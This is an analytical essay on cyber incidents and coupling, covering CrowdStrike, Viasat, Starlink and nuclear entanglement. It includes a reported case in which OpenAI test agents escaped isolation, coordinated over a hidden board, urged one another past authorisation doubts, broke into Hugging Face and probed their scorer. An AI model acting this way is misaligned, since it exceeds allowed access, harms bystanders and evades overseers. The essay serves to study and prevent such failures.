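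NotPetya fits the broad definition of an autonomous system because it needed no further help once released. It does not fit a narrower definition that requires some choice between goals or methods, but that definition would also exclude Starlink's collision avoidance and many other systems that armed forces and companies now use.

NotPetya is good evidence that software without any intelligence can do enormous damage once it is out of its owners' control, if it acts quickly and in thousands of identical copies. It is an imperfect example of a system accident because it was a deliberate attack, although the way it reached the hospitals in Pennsylvania closely resembles one.

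NotPetya provides almost no evidence about how a program with better judgement would behave. Such a program might recognise a hospital and leave it alone, or it might find a way past a defence that stopped its first attempt. NotPetya's copies all worked the same way, so a defender who had analysed one knew a great deal about the rest. That advantage would be much smaller against AI agents that could each choose a different method.

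## Automatic cyber defence and attacks by AI agents

Companies and armed forces let software block attacks on their networks because intruders often move faster than staff can respond. An intruder typically breaks into one computer and then uses it to reach others. The American security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported that in 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first computer to a second, an interval known as breakout time. The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike says the average was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. These figures come from a company that sells automatic defences and can count only the intrusions it sees.

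Staff who took nine minutes to notice an intruder and isolate the computer, as in the NotPetya example, would stop the average intruder with 20 minutes to spare but would be eight and a half minutes too late to stop the fastest. Software that took 30 seconds would be only three seconds too late.

AI models can now carry out long attacks without help, at least in simulation. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had finished it. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-defended network.

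### A faulty update on 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors a computer for signs of an attack and can block one without human approval. It runs partly in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, and loads early when the computer starts so that it can catch malicious programs that also load early. It needs frequent updates to recognise new attack techniques, and in 2024 CrowdStrike sent these updates to customers automatically.

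One of these updates crashed millions of computers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February, when the company introduced a new kind of check. Its definition listed 21 pieces of information to compare, but the program supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because the early updates accepted any value for the 21st piece, so the program never read it. On 19 July, a new update required a particular value, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing piece.

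Several safeguards had missed the mismatch. All 12 automated test cases accepted any value in the 21st position, and the tool that checked each update was designed on the assumption that the program would supply all 21. Several earlier updates had worked. CrowdStrike blames "the confluence of these issues", which sounds like Perrow's account of small failures that combine. But the last step was simple, and engineers understood it quickly. The accident owed more to how CrowdStrike distributed the update, sending it to all customers without first trying it on a small group.

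The company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that it crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of those that crashed belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* describes the affected machines as stuck in reboot loops, because Falcon reloaded the faulty file at each restart.

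Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did little for the rest. Some downloaded the corrected version between crashes. Most crashed too soon to receive it, so a technician had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the file, often in person. Encrypted machines also needed a recovery key.

More than 97% of Windows computers running Falcon were back online by 24 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), and about 99% by 29 July. Reaching 99% took about 200 times as long as withdrawing the file. The percentages make the repairs look faster than they were because they include computers that never crashed. For example, if a quarter of the computers had crashed, 3% still offline would mean that 12% of the crashed ones were still down.

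CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that computers running Linux or macOS do not use the file and were unaffected. An organisation with mixed operating systems therefore kept some of its machines, but one that ran only Windows with Falcon could lose almost all of its machines to a common-mode failure.

The patterns in the faulty file were rules that people had written, and CrowdStrike says they were separate from the program's AI models. The failure came from a bad instruction that the program applied on every computer at once, with deep access to each, rather than from poor machine judgement.

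CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages, waits after each stage to check for problems, and lets customers choose when to install them. If the first stage had covered 1% of the affected computers and someone had noticed the problem in time, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But loosening the coupling in this way also delays protection, which gives attackers more time. With three one-hour waits, the last customers would get a new defence three hours late, about six times the average breakout time.

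### Hundreds of AI agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. Each agent was a program, built on a language model, that chose its own actions to complete a task. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, so it ran them with some of their usual safeguards off. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet.

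METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best account of the scale. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents discovered a shared place to leave messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. These were a small share of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched. The counts are approximate because METR's three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

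The agents worked at an uneven pace during the Hugging Face intrusion. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. The agents took only 1,135 of these actions on 10 July, when they were mostly looking for a way in, and 7,677 on 11 July, or one every 11 seconds on average. The campaign lasted four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face's systems, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*.

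According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on 11 July. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access across several computer clusters. They eventually ran code on 41 data-processing workers.

The attack was not especially fast by the usual measure. Nearly two hours passed between the first command and the first confirmation that the agents were running commands on several workers, compared with CrowdStrike's 29-minute average for criminals. On these figures, autonomy and numbers mattered more than the speed of any one step, although SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* attributes the novelty to the attacker's speed and autonomy. Hundreds of agents could work in parallel through a weekend and share whatever one of them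 found.

The agents could also adapt, unlike the identical copies of NotPetya. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the internal service that agents had misused and closed the routes it knew about. Agents were back on the internet about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

Some decisions left people very little time to intervene. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that it was not authorised. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A supervisor would have had six minutes to prevent this, and would first have needed to know that the agents were talking to each other.

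### Nine days to identify the attacker

The people involved took far longer to understand the attack than the agents took to carry it out.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | OpenAI staff investigated an alert, traced it to the tests and decided not to stop them |
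| 5–7 July | OpenAI treated an outage as a security incident, made repairs and resumed testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which cut off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests |
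| 20 July | OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably the attackers |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

OpenAI discovered the attack about nine days after the first command ran on Hugging Face's servers. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials from its own investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

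OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, because they ran on its own computers. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, so the intervention window was long and positive. Stopping that run might not have prevented the July attack, which came from later runs, but a proper investigation of the messages might have exposed the problem before those runs started. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the agents' messages were, although another team had noticed them in May.

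This was more like Three Mile Island than a fast worm. OpenAI's staff had working controls and plenty of time, but the signs of trouble were spread across teams and nobody put them together. Speed began to matter once they saw an emergency. On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to shut down the tests, during which agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's clusters.

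Hugging Face detected the attack sooner, partly with the help of AI. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company credits a language model that sorts security warnings, and says AI analysed the attacker's log in hours, when such work usually takes days. The company lost some time because the commercial models it tried first refused to examine real attack code. Their safety rules could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company switched to a model it could run itself.

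In the later timeline, according to noze, several security tools raised warnings during the attack, but nobody connected them or raised their priority as they should have. The busiest day was a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

The damage was largely repairable. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the credentials and found no changes to the models and datasets that its customers use. However, the agents also copied private data, which Hugging Face cannot undo.

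### Software that strikes back

Software can also attack the computers from which an attack seems to come. In August 2014, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), told James Bamford of *Wired* that the agency was developing such a system, called MonsterMind. He said it would search internet traffic for signs of foreign attacks, block the attacks, and be able to strike back without human involvement. The NSA declined to comment. The public account comes from Snowden, so it is unclear whether the agency ever finished or used the system.

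Snowden's main objection was that attackers hide behind other people's computers. He said someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States might then retaliate against a Russian hospital.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked partly through an unrelated customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. If Hugging Face's software had retaliated immediately, it could have damaged that customer's systems while the agents continued from elsewhere. Even a perfect trace would have led to an American company that did not yet know it was attacking anyone. The two companies took nine days to identify the attacker, with the evidence on their own machines, whereas a retaliation system has only seconds to do so.

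Even retaliation planned by people can hit bystanders. The *Washington Post* reported in 2010 that the US military had taken down an extremist web forum two years earlier and unintentionally disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas.

Little is publicly known about whether any armed force now counter-attacks automatically. Since 2018, US Cyber Command has openly pursued a policy of disrupting attackers inside foreign networks, but published accounts describe operations that people planned. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but expressly excludes cyber capabilities. The best-known US rule on autonomous weapons would therefore not prevent a system like MonsterMind, though this is not evidence that the United States has one. Japan passed a law in 2025 that allows its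 police and armed forces to disable servers used in a serious attack, normally with prior approval from an independent body.

### Which responses can people undo?

Automatic defences differ greatly in how much harm a mistake does and how easily someone can reverse it.

| Response | Likely harm if the software is wrong | How people undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Block a connection | Legitimate traffic stops | Remove the block, often within minutes |
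| Isolate a computer or site | A factory or hospital loses systems it needs | Reconnect it, if staff still have access |
| Counter-attack | A bystander loses data or services, or a government retaliates | Often impossible |

There is a good case for letting software block and isolate by itself, because a person can usually correct its mistakes and waiting for approval may take longer than the attack. The case for letting it counter-attack by itself is very weak. Oktenli's proposal for satellites makes a similar distinction.

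However, whether a response can be reversed depends on more than its type. Anyone with access to a computer can delete a bad file in moments, but on 19 July 2024 the file itself blocked that access. Isolation can also do permanent harm before anyone lifts it, for example if doctors cannot open a patient's records during an emergency. And an attacker who knows the rules may trigger them by faking an intrusion so that a factory cuts itself off.

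If both sides automate counter-attacks, they could also escalate in a loop, with each system treating the other's response as a new attack and responding to it. Trading algorithms reacted to one another in a similar way during the flash crash, but there an exchange could halt trading, whereas no equivalent body could halt both sides of a cyber conflict.

### Isolation as a buffer

Automatic isolation can loosen a network's coupling if it cuts off infected computers early enough. A simple calculation shows how early that has to be:

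**new infections per infected computer = infection rate × time until isolation**

If each infected computer infects fewer than one other on average before defence software isolates it, the outbreak dies out. An intruder who reaches one new computer every 29 minutes makes no lasting progress if the software isolates each one within 10 minutes. At Merck, the number of computers infected by the NotPetya worm doubled every 7 seconds, so each one infected another about every 10 seconds. Software that took 30 seconds to isolate each computer would let it infect about three others first, so the software would have to disconnect the whole site rather than individual computers.

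This makes isolation very effective against human intruders and most criminal attacks, but much less effective against the fastest worms. Isolation also works only if the software recognises the attack. The agents at Hugging Face used valid stolen credentials for much of what they did, and software that isolated every computer with an unusual login would disrupt a lot of ordinary work.

OpenAI concluded from the incident that the industry needs safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". This is reasonable, but the CrowdStrike failure shows how much damage such safeguards can do when they go wrong. A defence that acts on millions of computers within minutes needs limits, such as a cap on how many machines it may isolate before a person reviews the evidence. The cap would also reduce protection in a real attack, so its best level depends on whether false alarms or fast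 worms are the greater danger to that network.

### Slow preparation and frequent failure

Ambitious cyber operations are mostly slow, so breakout times and fast worms give a misleading picture of cyber operations as a whole. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that speed, intensity and control conflict, so an operation that improves on one usually loses on the others.

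Attacks on Ukraine's electricity supply support his argument. Intruders spent at least six months inside the networks of several power companies before cutting off about 225,000 customers in December 2015. Operators restored the supply within hours by working switches by hand. A second attack, in December 2016, blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. The security company Dragos later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable protective equipment, which could have led to lasting damage, but that errors in their code stopped them.

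An attacker's slow preparation loosens the coupling only if the defenders notice it. The intruders who attacked the Ukrainian power companies spent six months preparing, which gave the companies a long time to intervene, but the companies did not know about the intrusion. Once the attackers acted, the power went out almost immediately. The NotPetya attackers also had hidden access for months before they released malware that spread in minutes.

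AI agents may also shorten the preparation for an attack. OpenAI's agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server less than four days after regaining internet access. That is quick for an intrusion into an unfamiliar company, although breaking into a data-processing service is much easier than working out how to sabotage a power grid.

OpenAI also records many unsuccessful attempts by the agents, which sometimes got in each other's way. METR found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to check how they had obtained their answers. The scorer made no such check, so the break-in did not help them.

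Failure matters less to an attacker who can try many times. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1% chance of finding a way in, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one succeeded. Real agents' chances are not independent, because agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, but an agent that succeeds can help the others by sharing its way in. More attempts could also help the defenders, because each failure is another chance to set off an alarm. OpenAI and Hugging Face both had alarms, but nobody at either company connected them in time to prevent the break-in.

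## The cyberattack on Viasat's satellite network in 2022

On 24 February 2022, at about the time Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The modems connected customers to KA-SAT, a broadband satellite owned by the American company Viasat. The attackers broke into a computer network on the ground and did not interfere with the satellite itself. The attack affected households, wind farms and possibly soldiers because they all relied on the same satellite service.

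On 10 May, Western governments blamed Russia. Britain's cyber security agency called Russia's responsibility "almost certain", and the UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* names the Ukrainian military as the probable main target. In *Attribution of Russia’s Malicious Cyber Activity Against Ukraine*, Blinken (2022) said the United States believed Russia wanted to disrupt Ukrainian command and control. An EU declaration condemned the "indiscriminate" outages in Ukraine and several EU countries. Norway joined the declaration, and its Foreign Ministry published it in *EU-erklæring om russiske cyberangrep mot Ukraina* (2022).

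### One set of commands for tens of thousands of modems

According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attackers got in through a virtual private network (VPN), which staff use to reach internal systems remotely. They then moved to the part of the network that manages customers' modems and sent ordinary management commands to many modems at once. People chose the targets and the timing. The modems executed the commands, which overwrote data that a modem needs to connect.

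Viasat's head of information security, Mark Colaluca, said at a conference in 2023 that the attackers had disabled 40,000 to 45,000 of the network's 110,000 to 120,000 modems, according to CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*. In 2022, Viasat had blamed a misconfigured VPN, but Colaluca said the company still did not know how the attackers had first gained access to the VPN.

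There was time to stop the attackers. They failed to log in several times on the evening of 23 February, at about 5 p.m. according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* and 6 p.m. according to CyberScoop. If both used Italian time, this was 11 or 12 hours before most of the modems went offline. At 03:02 UTC the next day, staff noticed a flood of malicious traffic from modems in Ukraine and began to force those modems off the network, but others took their place. The number of modems online fell slowly until about 04:15, then much faster for about 45 minutes.

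The flood of traffic gave staff more than an hour's warning but drew their attention to the wrong problem. They had several hours to stop the intrusion, but practically no time to protect any one modem once the attackers sent it a command, which took about a quarter of a second to arrive through a satellite in geostationary orbit. The link between the management network and the modems was the most tightly coupled in the chain, because nothing along it checked whether a valid command was also sensible.

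The attackers also tried to prevent recovery. They overwhelmed Viasat's servers with more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, so modems that had lost their connection could not reconnect, and they targeted specific terminals to keep them offline. The floods of requests continued for several weeks.

Accounts of the damage to the modems seem to conflict. Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022) reports that the British government quoted Viasat as saying the modems "cannot be repaired", and that an American official, Rob Joyce, said they had to go back to the factory. Viasat's own report found no physical damage and concluded that a factory reset would restore them fully. The accounts probably differ because many customers could not do the reset themselves, and a modem with no connection could not download a fix. CrowdStrike's faulty file blocked its own repair in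 a similar way. Viasat updated some modems over the air, but by the end of March it had also shipped nearly 30,000 replacements.

### The wind turbines that kept running

The German manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines, which had a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts. Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022) reports that they were spread across central Europe, though later accounts often place them all in Germany. Enercon's first statement, published by Evwind, said that the turbines were in no danger and continued to generate electricity in automatic mode, which contradicts The Record's description of them as malfunctioning.

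The modems and the turbines were loosely coupled because each turbine could regulate itself by fixed rules. Enercon's technicians used the satellite connection to monitor the turbines and reset them after a fault. Grid operators could still reduce a turbine's output if the grid required it, because they had separate access that still worked.

The outage would have been dangerous if the turbines had been designed to stop when they lost their link, as many ground robots in Ukraine do. In a strong wind, the grid could have lost up to 11 gigawatts in under an hour, and operators in continental Europe hold reserves for a sudden loss of only 3 gigawatts.

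The turbines could not run unattended indefinitely, because a technician had to drive out and reset a turbine by hand after a fault. If, for illustration, each turbine needed a reset once every two months, 5,800 turbines would require about 97 visits a day. Enercon also asked owners to report anything unusual, since its monitoring no longer worked. In robotics terms, the turbines had a long neglect time, but each week without a connection reduced how much of it remained.

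By 22 March, 26 days after the attack, Enercon had reconnected more than half the turbines, with 677 wind farms back online and 618 still cut off, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. Most of the modems had gone offline within 45 minutes, but Enercon took until 19 April, 54 days after the attack, to pass 95%, according to Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*. Technicians had to replace hardware or connect the turbines through mobile networks, because many wind farms had no backup link. Enercon began preparing a backup link to sell to them.

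Viasat sold the service through distributors and did not usually deal with final customers. Colaluca said a large wind farm had depended on it "unbeknownst to us". The attackers may not have known about the wind farm either. This hidden dependence is the clearest sign of interactive complexity in the case. It resembles the private connection that carried NotPetya to a hospital group in Pennsylvania.

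### What Ukraine's forces lost

The effect on the Ukrainian military is much harder to establish. Reuters reviewed government contracts showing that KA-SAT served military and police units. In March 2022, Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, described "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war". Journalists took this to mean that the army had struggled to coordinate its forces.

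Zhora later denied that the hack had a huge impact on military communications. He said in an interview for Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications* that the army mainly used land lines and had lost only a backup. His original answer had not mentioned the military specifically, so the two statements are compatible. Critics replied that land lines do not reach soldiers at the front, who would have needed satellites once Russia jammed their radios. But a person who had worked with the Ukrainian military said it had too little Viasat equipment for the loss to matter much.

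The Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation in Washington, judges it "plausible—though unconfirmed" that the attack made communications at the front worse. That seems right, because a forward unit whose radio was already jammed may have had no backup, unlike a headquarters with working land lines. Viasat's statement that the attack spared its government users does not rule this out, because it covers only the users Viasat managed directly, and a Ukrainian unit could have been on the consumer service. Ukraine has a reason to play down its losses, and Western governments that wanted to condemn the attack had a reason to stress them.

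### Acton's theory of entanglement

Soldiers, households and wind farms all depended on Viasat's network, so an attack on one group affected the others. This shared dependence is called entanglement, and the most serious concern about it involves nuclear weapons. James Acton, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear policy programme, studies systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, such as satellites that detect missile launches and networks that carry orders. In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), he argued that conventional attacks on these systems could start a nuclear war that neither side wanted.

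In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) calls such a strike an "incidental attack" if the attacker only wants to weaken the other side's conventional operations but also damages its nuclear command system. He gives four reasons why the risk is growing: conventional and cyber weapons can reach more of these systems, nuclear forces rely more on systems they share with conventional forces, the United States has cut back on spares to save money, and American, Russian and Chinese war plans all allow for attacks on them. An attacker can have good reasons to strike these systems in a conventional war. American early-warning satellites, for example, also help to trigger defences against non-nuclear missiles, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

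Russia's attack on Viasat was apparently aimed at military communications and hit a system that many other users shared, but there is no public evidence that any nuclear force depended on its modems.

Acton's 2018 article describes three ways an attack on a shared system could lead to nuclear escalation. The oldest is crisis instability, in which a government fears, rightly or wrongly, that it is about to lose its nuclear weapons and feels pressure to use them first. It might also threaten to use them or disperse its mobile missiles, which could make nuclear use more likely later. The Viasat attack provides no evidence about crisis instability because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons.

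The second is misinterpreted warning. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes a conflict in which the United States wrongly concludes that Russia is mounting a cyberattack on its early-warning system. American leaders might think Russia wanted to weaken their missile defences before a nuclear strike. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review had raised the possibility of a nuclear response to such an attack, even if the attack was not nuclear.

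Damage to the warning system also makes the mistake harder to correct. Suppose an intercontinental missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and satellites detect it after one minute but ground radar only 15 minutes before impact. Losing the satellites would tighten coupling by cutting the time for a decision from 29 minutes to 15. It would also increase complexity, because leaders could not tell during the first half of a missile's flight whether an attack was under way.

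The Viasat attack does not illustrate this mechanism, because KA-SAT had no warning role. But the attack may make misinterpretation more likely in future. The outage came at the start of an invasion, so anyone who had read it as preparation for something much larger would have been right. A government that loses a satellite service in a later crisis may remember this and read the loss the same way.

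Acton's third mechanism, the damage-limitation window, had no parallel in the Viasat case. It concerns an attacker's plans rather than its fears for its own weapons. The United States plans to destroy some of an enemy's nuclear forces in a war to reduce the damage it would suffer. If it expected to lose the command systems needed for this, it might act early, while it still could. In a preface added later, Acton stressed that he did not think this would work against Russia or China. Leaders might still be reluctant to give up the option, partly because they might not understand how likely it was to fail.

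### Mistakes that cyber operations make easier

The 2020 essay adds three mistakes that are more likely with cyber operations than with missiles. All three are closer to what happened at Viasat.

A government might mistake spying for an attack. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) explain in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* that most cyberattacks require preparation inside the target's network, which the target often cannot distinguish from espionage. Viasat's attackers spent hours in the management network, where they could see how many modems were online. Nobody noticed them, so no such mistake occurred, but staff who had found them then could not have known whether they meant to watch the modems or disable them.

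An attack can also spread further than the attackers intended, for example from a conventional military network to a nuclear one. Acton argues that planners can estimate what surrounds a target in physical space much better than they can map its connections to other networks. This is the mechanism that Viasat illustrates best, although the damage there did not spread from one network to another, as NotPetya did. The wind farms lost their connection because they used the same kind of modem on the same part of the network as the presumed target. The attackers may have known that they would hit bystanders without caring who they were.

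Finally, a government might blame the wrong country. In February 1998, the United States discovered an intrusion into its military networks while it was preparing to bomb Iraq. Officials assumed that Iraq was responsible, but the culprits were teenagers in the United States, Canada and Israel. After the Viasat attack, Western governments took 75 days to blame Russia publicly, although its invasion of Ukraine had made it the obvious suspect from the first morning. A government in a crisis might have to respond within hours, but it took nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to AI agents.

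Fear of losing communications can be dangerous even if no attack takes place. Acton warns that governments may give lower-ranking officers authority to launch nuclear weapons in case orders can no longer reach them, and that an officer could then mistake a local breakdown for an attack. This is an extreme case of Perrow's conflict between central control and local judgement, because a broken link can block orders from the top, but delegating the decision increases the number of people who could make a fatal mistake. Acton notes that the United States no longer delegates launch authority in this way.

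### Why the attack did not escalate

The attack disrupted services in several NATO countries, but none responded with force. They publicly blamed Russia and gave Ukraine more help, including satellite phones and data terminals from the United States. New sanctions followed the same week as the attribution. Kristina Walter of the US National Security Agency said they were not explicitly tied to the Viasat attack but resulted from the attribution.

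Some researchers had predicted this kind of restraint. Before the attack, the Cato Institute, an American think tank, argued that cyber operations had not led to escalation so far, but warned that more aggressive American policies could change that. Lonergan, in *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace*, attributes the lack of escalation to the secrecy of cyber operations and governments' ability to plausibly deny them, which leave time for tempers to cool. Buchanan and Cunningham discuss the view that bloodless attacks may offer ways to de-escalate a crisis.

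The Viasat attack only weakly supports these arguments. Russia was already launching a full-scale invasion, so a cyberattack could hardly have made its conflict with Ukraine much worse. NATO governments also had strong reasons to stay out of the war, regardless of any damage to modems in their countries. The attack's effects outside Ukraine were modest and repairable. A similar attack on a nuclear-armed state during a tense peace would be a much better test, but there is no such case to study.

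The optimists also make an exception for the systems that worry Acton. Lonergan accepts that cyber operations could cause inadvertent escalation where conventional and nuclear forces depend on the same digital systems, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Most cyber operations probably give governments a way to compete without open war, but harmless operations against other targets are little evidence that an attack on nuclear command and control would also be harmless.

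Opinion on space is similarly divided. A report by NSI, an American research company, recommends that the United States prepare proportionate responses to hostile acts in orbit that fall short of war. It also warns that fighting in space for conventional purposes would threaten nuclear missions, because conventional and nuclear missions now share so much, and that commercial and military satellites are increasingly entangled. An example from 2026 fits each point. No known attack followed Cosmos 2612's close approach to a commercial satellite, but in Petersen and colleagues' model of a nuclear detonation in low orbit, the attacker could not confine the damage to an enemy's satellites.

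### Reducing the risk

Acton thinks governments should start with measures they can take alone. Military planners could learn how their attacks might look to the other side, and senior civilians could approve the riskiest cyber operations. Greater awareness would take almost no resources and might prevent a commander from mistaking a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one. Agreements would be harder, but he suggests a ban on testing anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude, to protect the most important shared satellites, and a norm against cyber interference with command systems.

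He acknowledges that shared systems make such a norm difficult to define. A rule protecting nuclear command systems, for example, would not have covered KA-SAT's consumer broadband service. A rule covering every service with military users would protect much civilian infrastructure, but states at war would be unlikely to obey it. They would also be reluctant to list the commercial services their forces use, because an enemy could use the list to choose targets.

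## Ukrainian and Russian dependence on Starlink

The first Starlink terminals reached Ukraine two days into the Russian invasion, just after an attack on Viasat had cut off many satellite modems, according to Euromaidan Press' *The Musk factor* (2025). By 2026, Ukrainian crews used Starlink to steer ground robots, heavy supply drones, long-range strike drones and interceptor drones. A supply robot near Pokrovsk and an interceptor over Kyiv have different crews, speeds and software, and are connected only by their reliance on Starlink. If the service fails, both lose contact with their operators.

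Three interruptions had quite different causes.

| Start | Cause | Who lost service | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2025 | SpaceX's own software failed | Users worldwide | About 2.5 hours |
| Early February 2026 | SpaceX began to accept only approved terminals in Ukraine | Russian forces | Partial, after several weeks |
| 13–14 October 2026 | Someone set a speed limit on Starshield, the military version | Fast-moving Ukrainian drones and helicopters | About 10 days, with new limits from 10 November |

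### The software failure of July 2025

Michael Nicolls of SpaceX attributed the July outage to a failure of the internal software that runs Starlink's core network. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote at 10:41 p.m. local time that Starlink was down along the entire front, and later wrote that service had returned by about 1:05 a.m. He said crews had flown combat missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance. His account does not include the number of failed missions or lost machines.

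Starlink has thousands of satellites, and one can usually take over from another. But they all depended on the same software, so when it failed they became useless at the same time. Maersk's 150 copies of its user directory had become useless together for the same reason. Nobody in Ukraine could repair the fault, so crews could only wait or work without Starlink.

### The list that cut off Russian terminals

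Russian forces had no permission to use Starlink, but they had smuggled in thousands of terminals through Dubai and former Soviet republics, according to the American television station WSFL. On 27 January 2026, a Russian drone, reportedly steered through Starlink, hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people. The Insider's *No connection* (2026) reports that by 31 January, terminals in Ukraine lost their signal if they moved faster than 90 kilometres an hour. On 2 February, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a list of approved terminals, and SpaceX disconnected the rest within days.

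Russian commanders lost live video of the battlefield and contact with some of their troops. WSFL reports that ground robots stopped and soldiers had to enter the kill zone in their place, which its sources said increased Russian casualties. The Greek news site Reporter.gr says only that the robots became much less useful, so some may have kept working over other links.

Russian soldiers first responded by repeatedly restarting their terminals, which helped Ukrainian forces locate them. Russian units then set up repeaters and relay stations, but the technicians who climbed towers to install them became easy targets for drones. The units also relied more on ordinary radio, which Ukrainians could intercept. One Ukrainian specialist told Reporter.gr that his side heard direct orders, including the routes troops would take, sometimes a day in advance.

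Russia also had fibre-optic lines, Wi-Fi radio bridges and digital modems, but none was as fast or convenient as Starlink, according to *Russian forces thrown into communications chaos after Starlink cutoff* (Thubron, 2026). Ukraine's defence ministry said Russia was recruiting Ukrainians to register terminals in their own names. Reporter.gr reports that coordination eventually recovered to about 60% of its earlier level, but does not explain the basis for this figure. Reuters reported that Alexei Krivoruchko, a Russian deputy defence minister, admitted on 18 February that the terminals had been off for two weeks but denied any effect on drone operations. His denial is hard to believe, given the effort Russian units put into finding substitutes.

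Ukraine regained territory in the same weeks. The Insider reports that it retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, and Ukraine later claimed about 390 square kilometres (150 square miles). The evidence cannot establish that the cutoff caused these gains, although CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine* says they came "as a result" of it. The timing fits, and front-line soldiers called the loss of Starlink decisive, but they also acknowledged other factors. Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, which analyses the war from open sources, noted that most of the land was open fields and small villages. Russia meanwhile continued its own offensive, according to blue News' *Musk and Ukraine cut off the Russians' network*.

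The February measures against Russian drones also affected Ukrainian crews. Some lost drones because they did not know about the speed limit, and approved terminals still cut out at 60 to 90 kilometres an hour, according to the Ukrainian defence outlet Oboronka, whose report appeared in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Volodymyr Stepanets, founder of a community of Ukrainian Starlink users, told Oboronka that SpaceX could not technically lift the limit only for approved terminals. Units therefore moved their fast drones to Starshield, which for them was in practice a Starlink subscription without a speed limit, and this left those drones dependent on a single subscription plan.

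### The speed limit of October 2026

On the night of 13–14 October, Starshield terminals began to lose their connection without warning. A soldier told Oboronka that his unit first blamed the weather, because its ordinary Starlink terminal still worked. By morning the unit's other Starshield terminals had failed too, and it warned other units not to launch drones. Some crews that already had drones in the air lost them.

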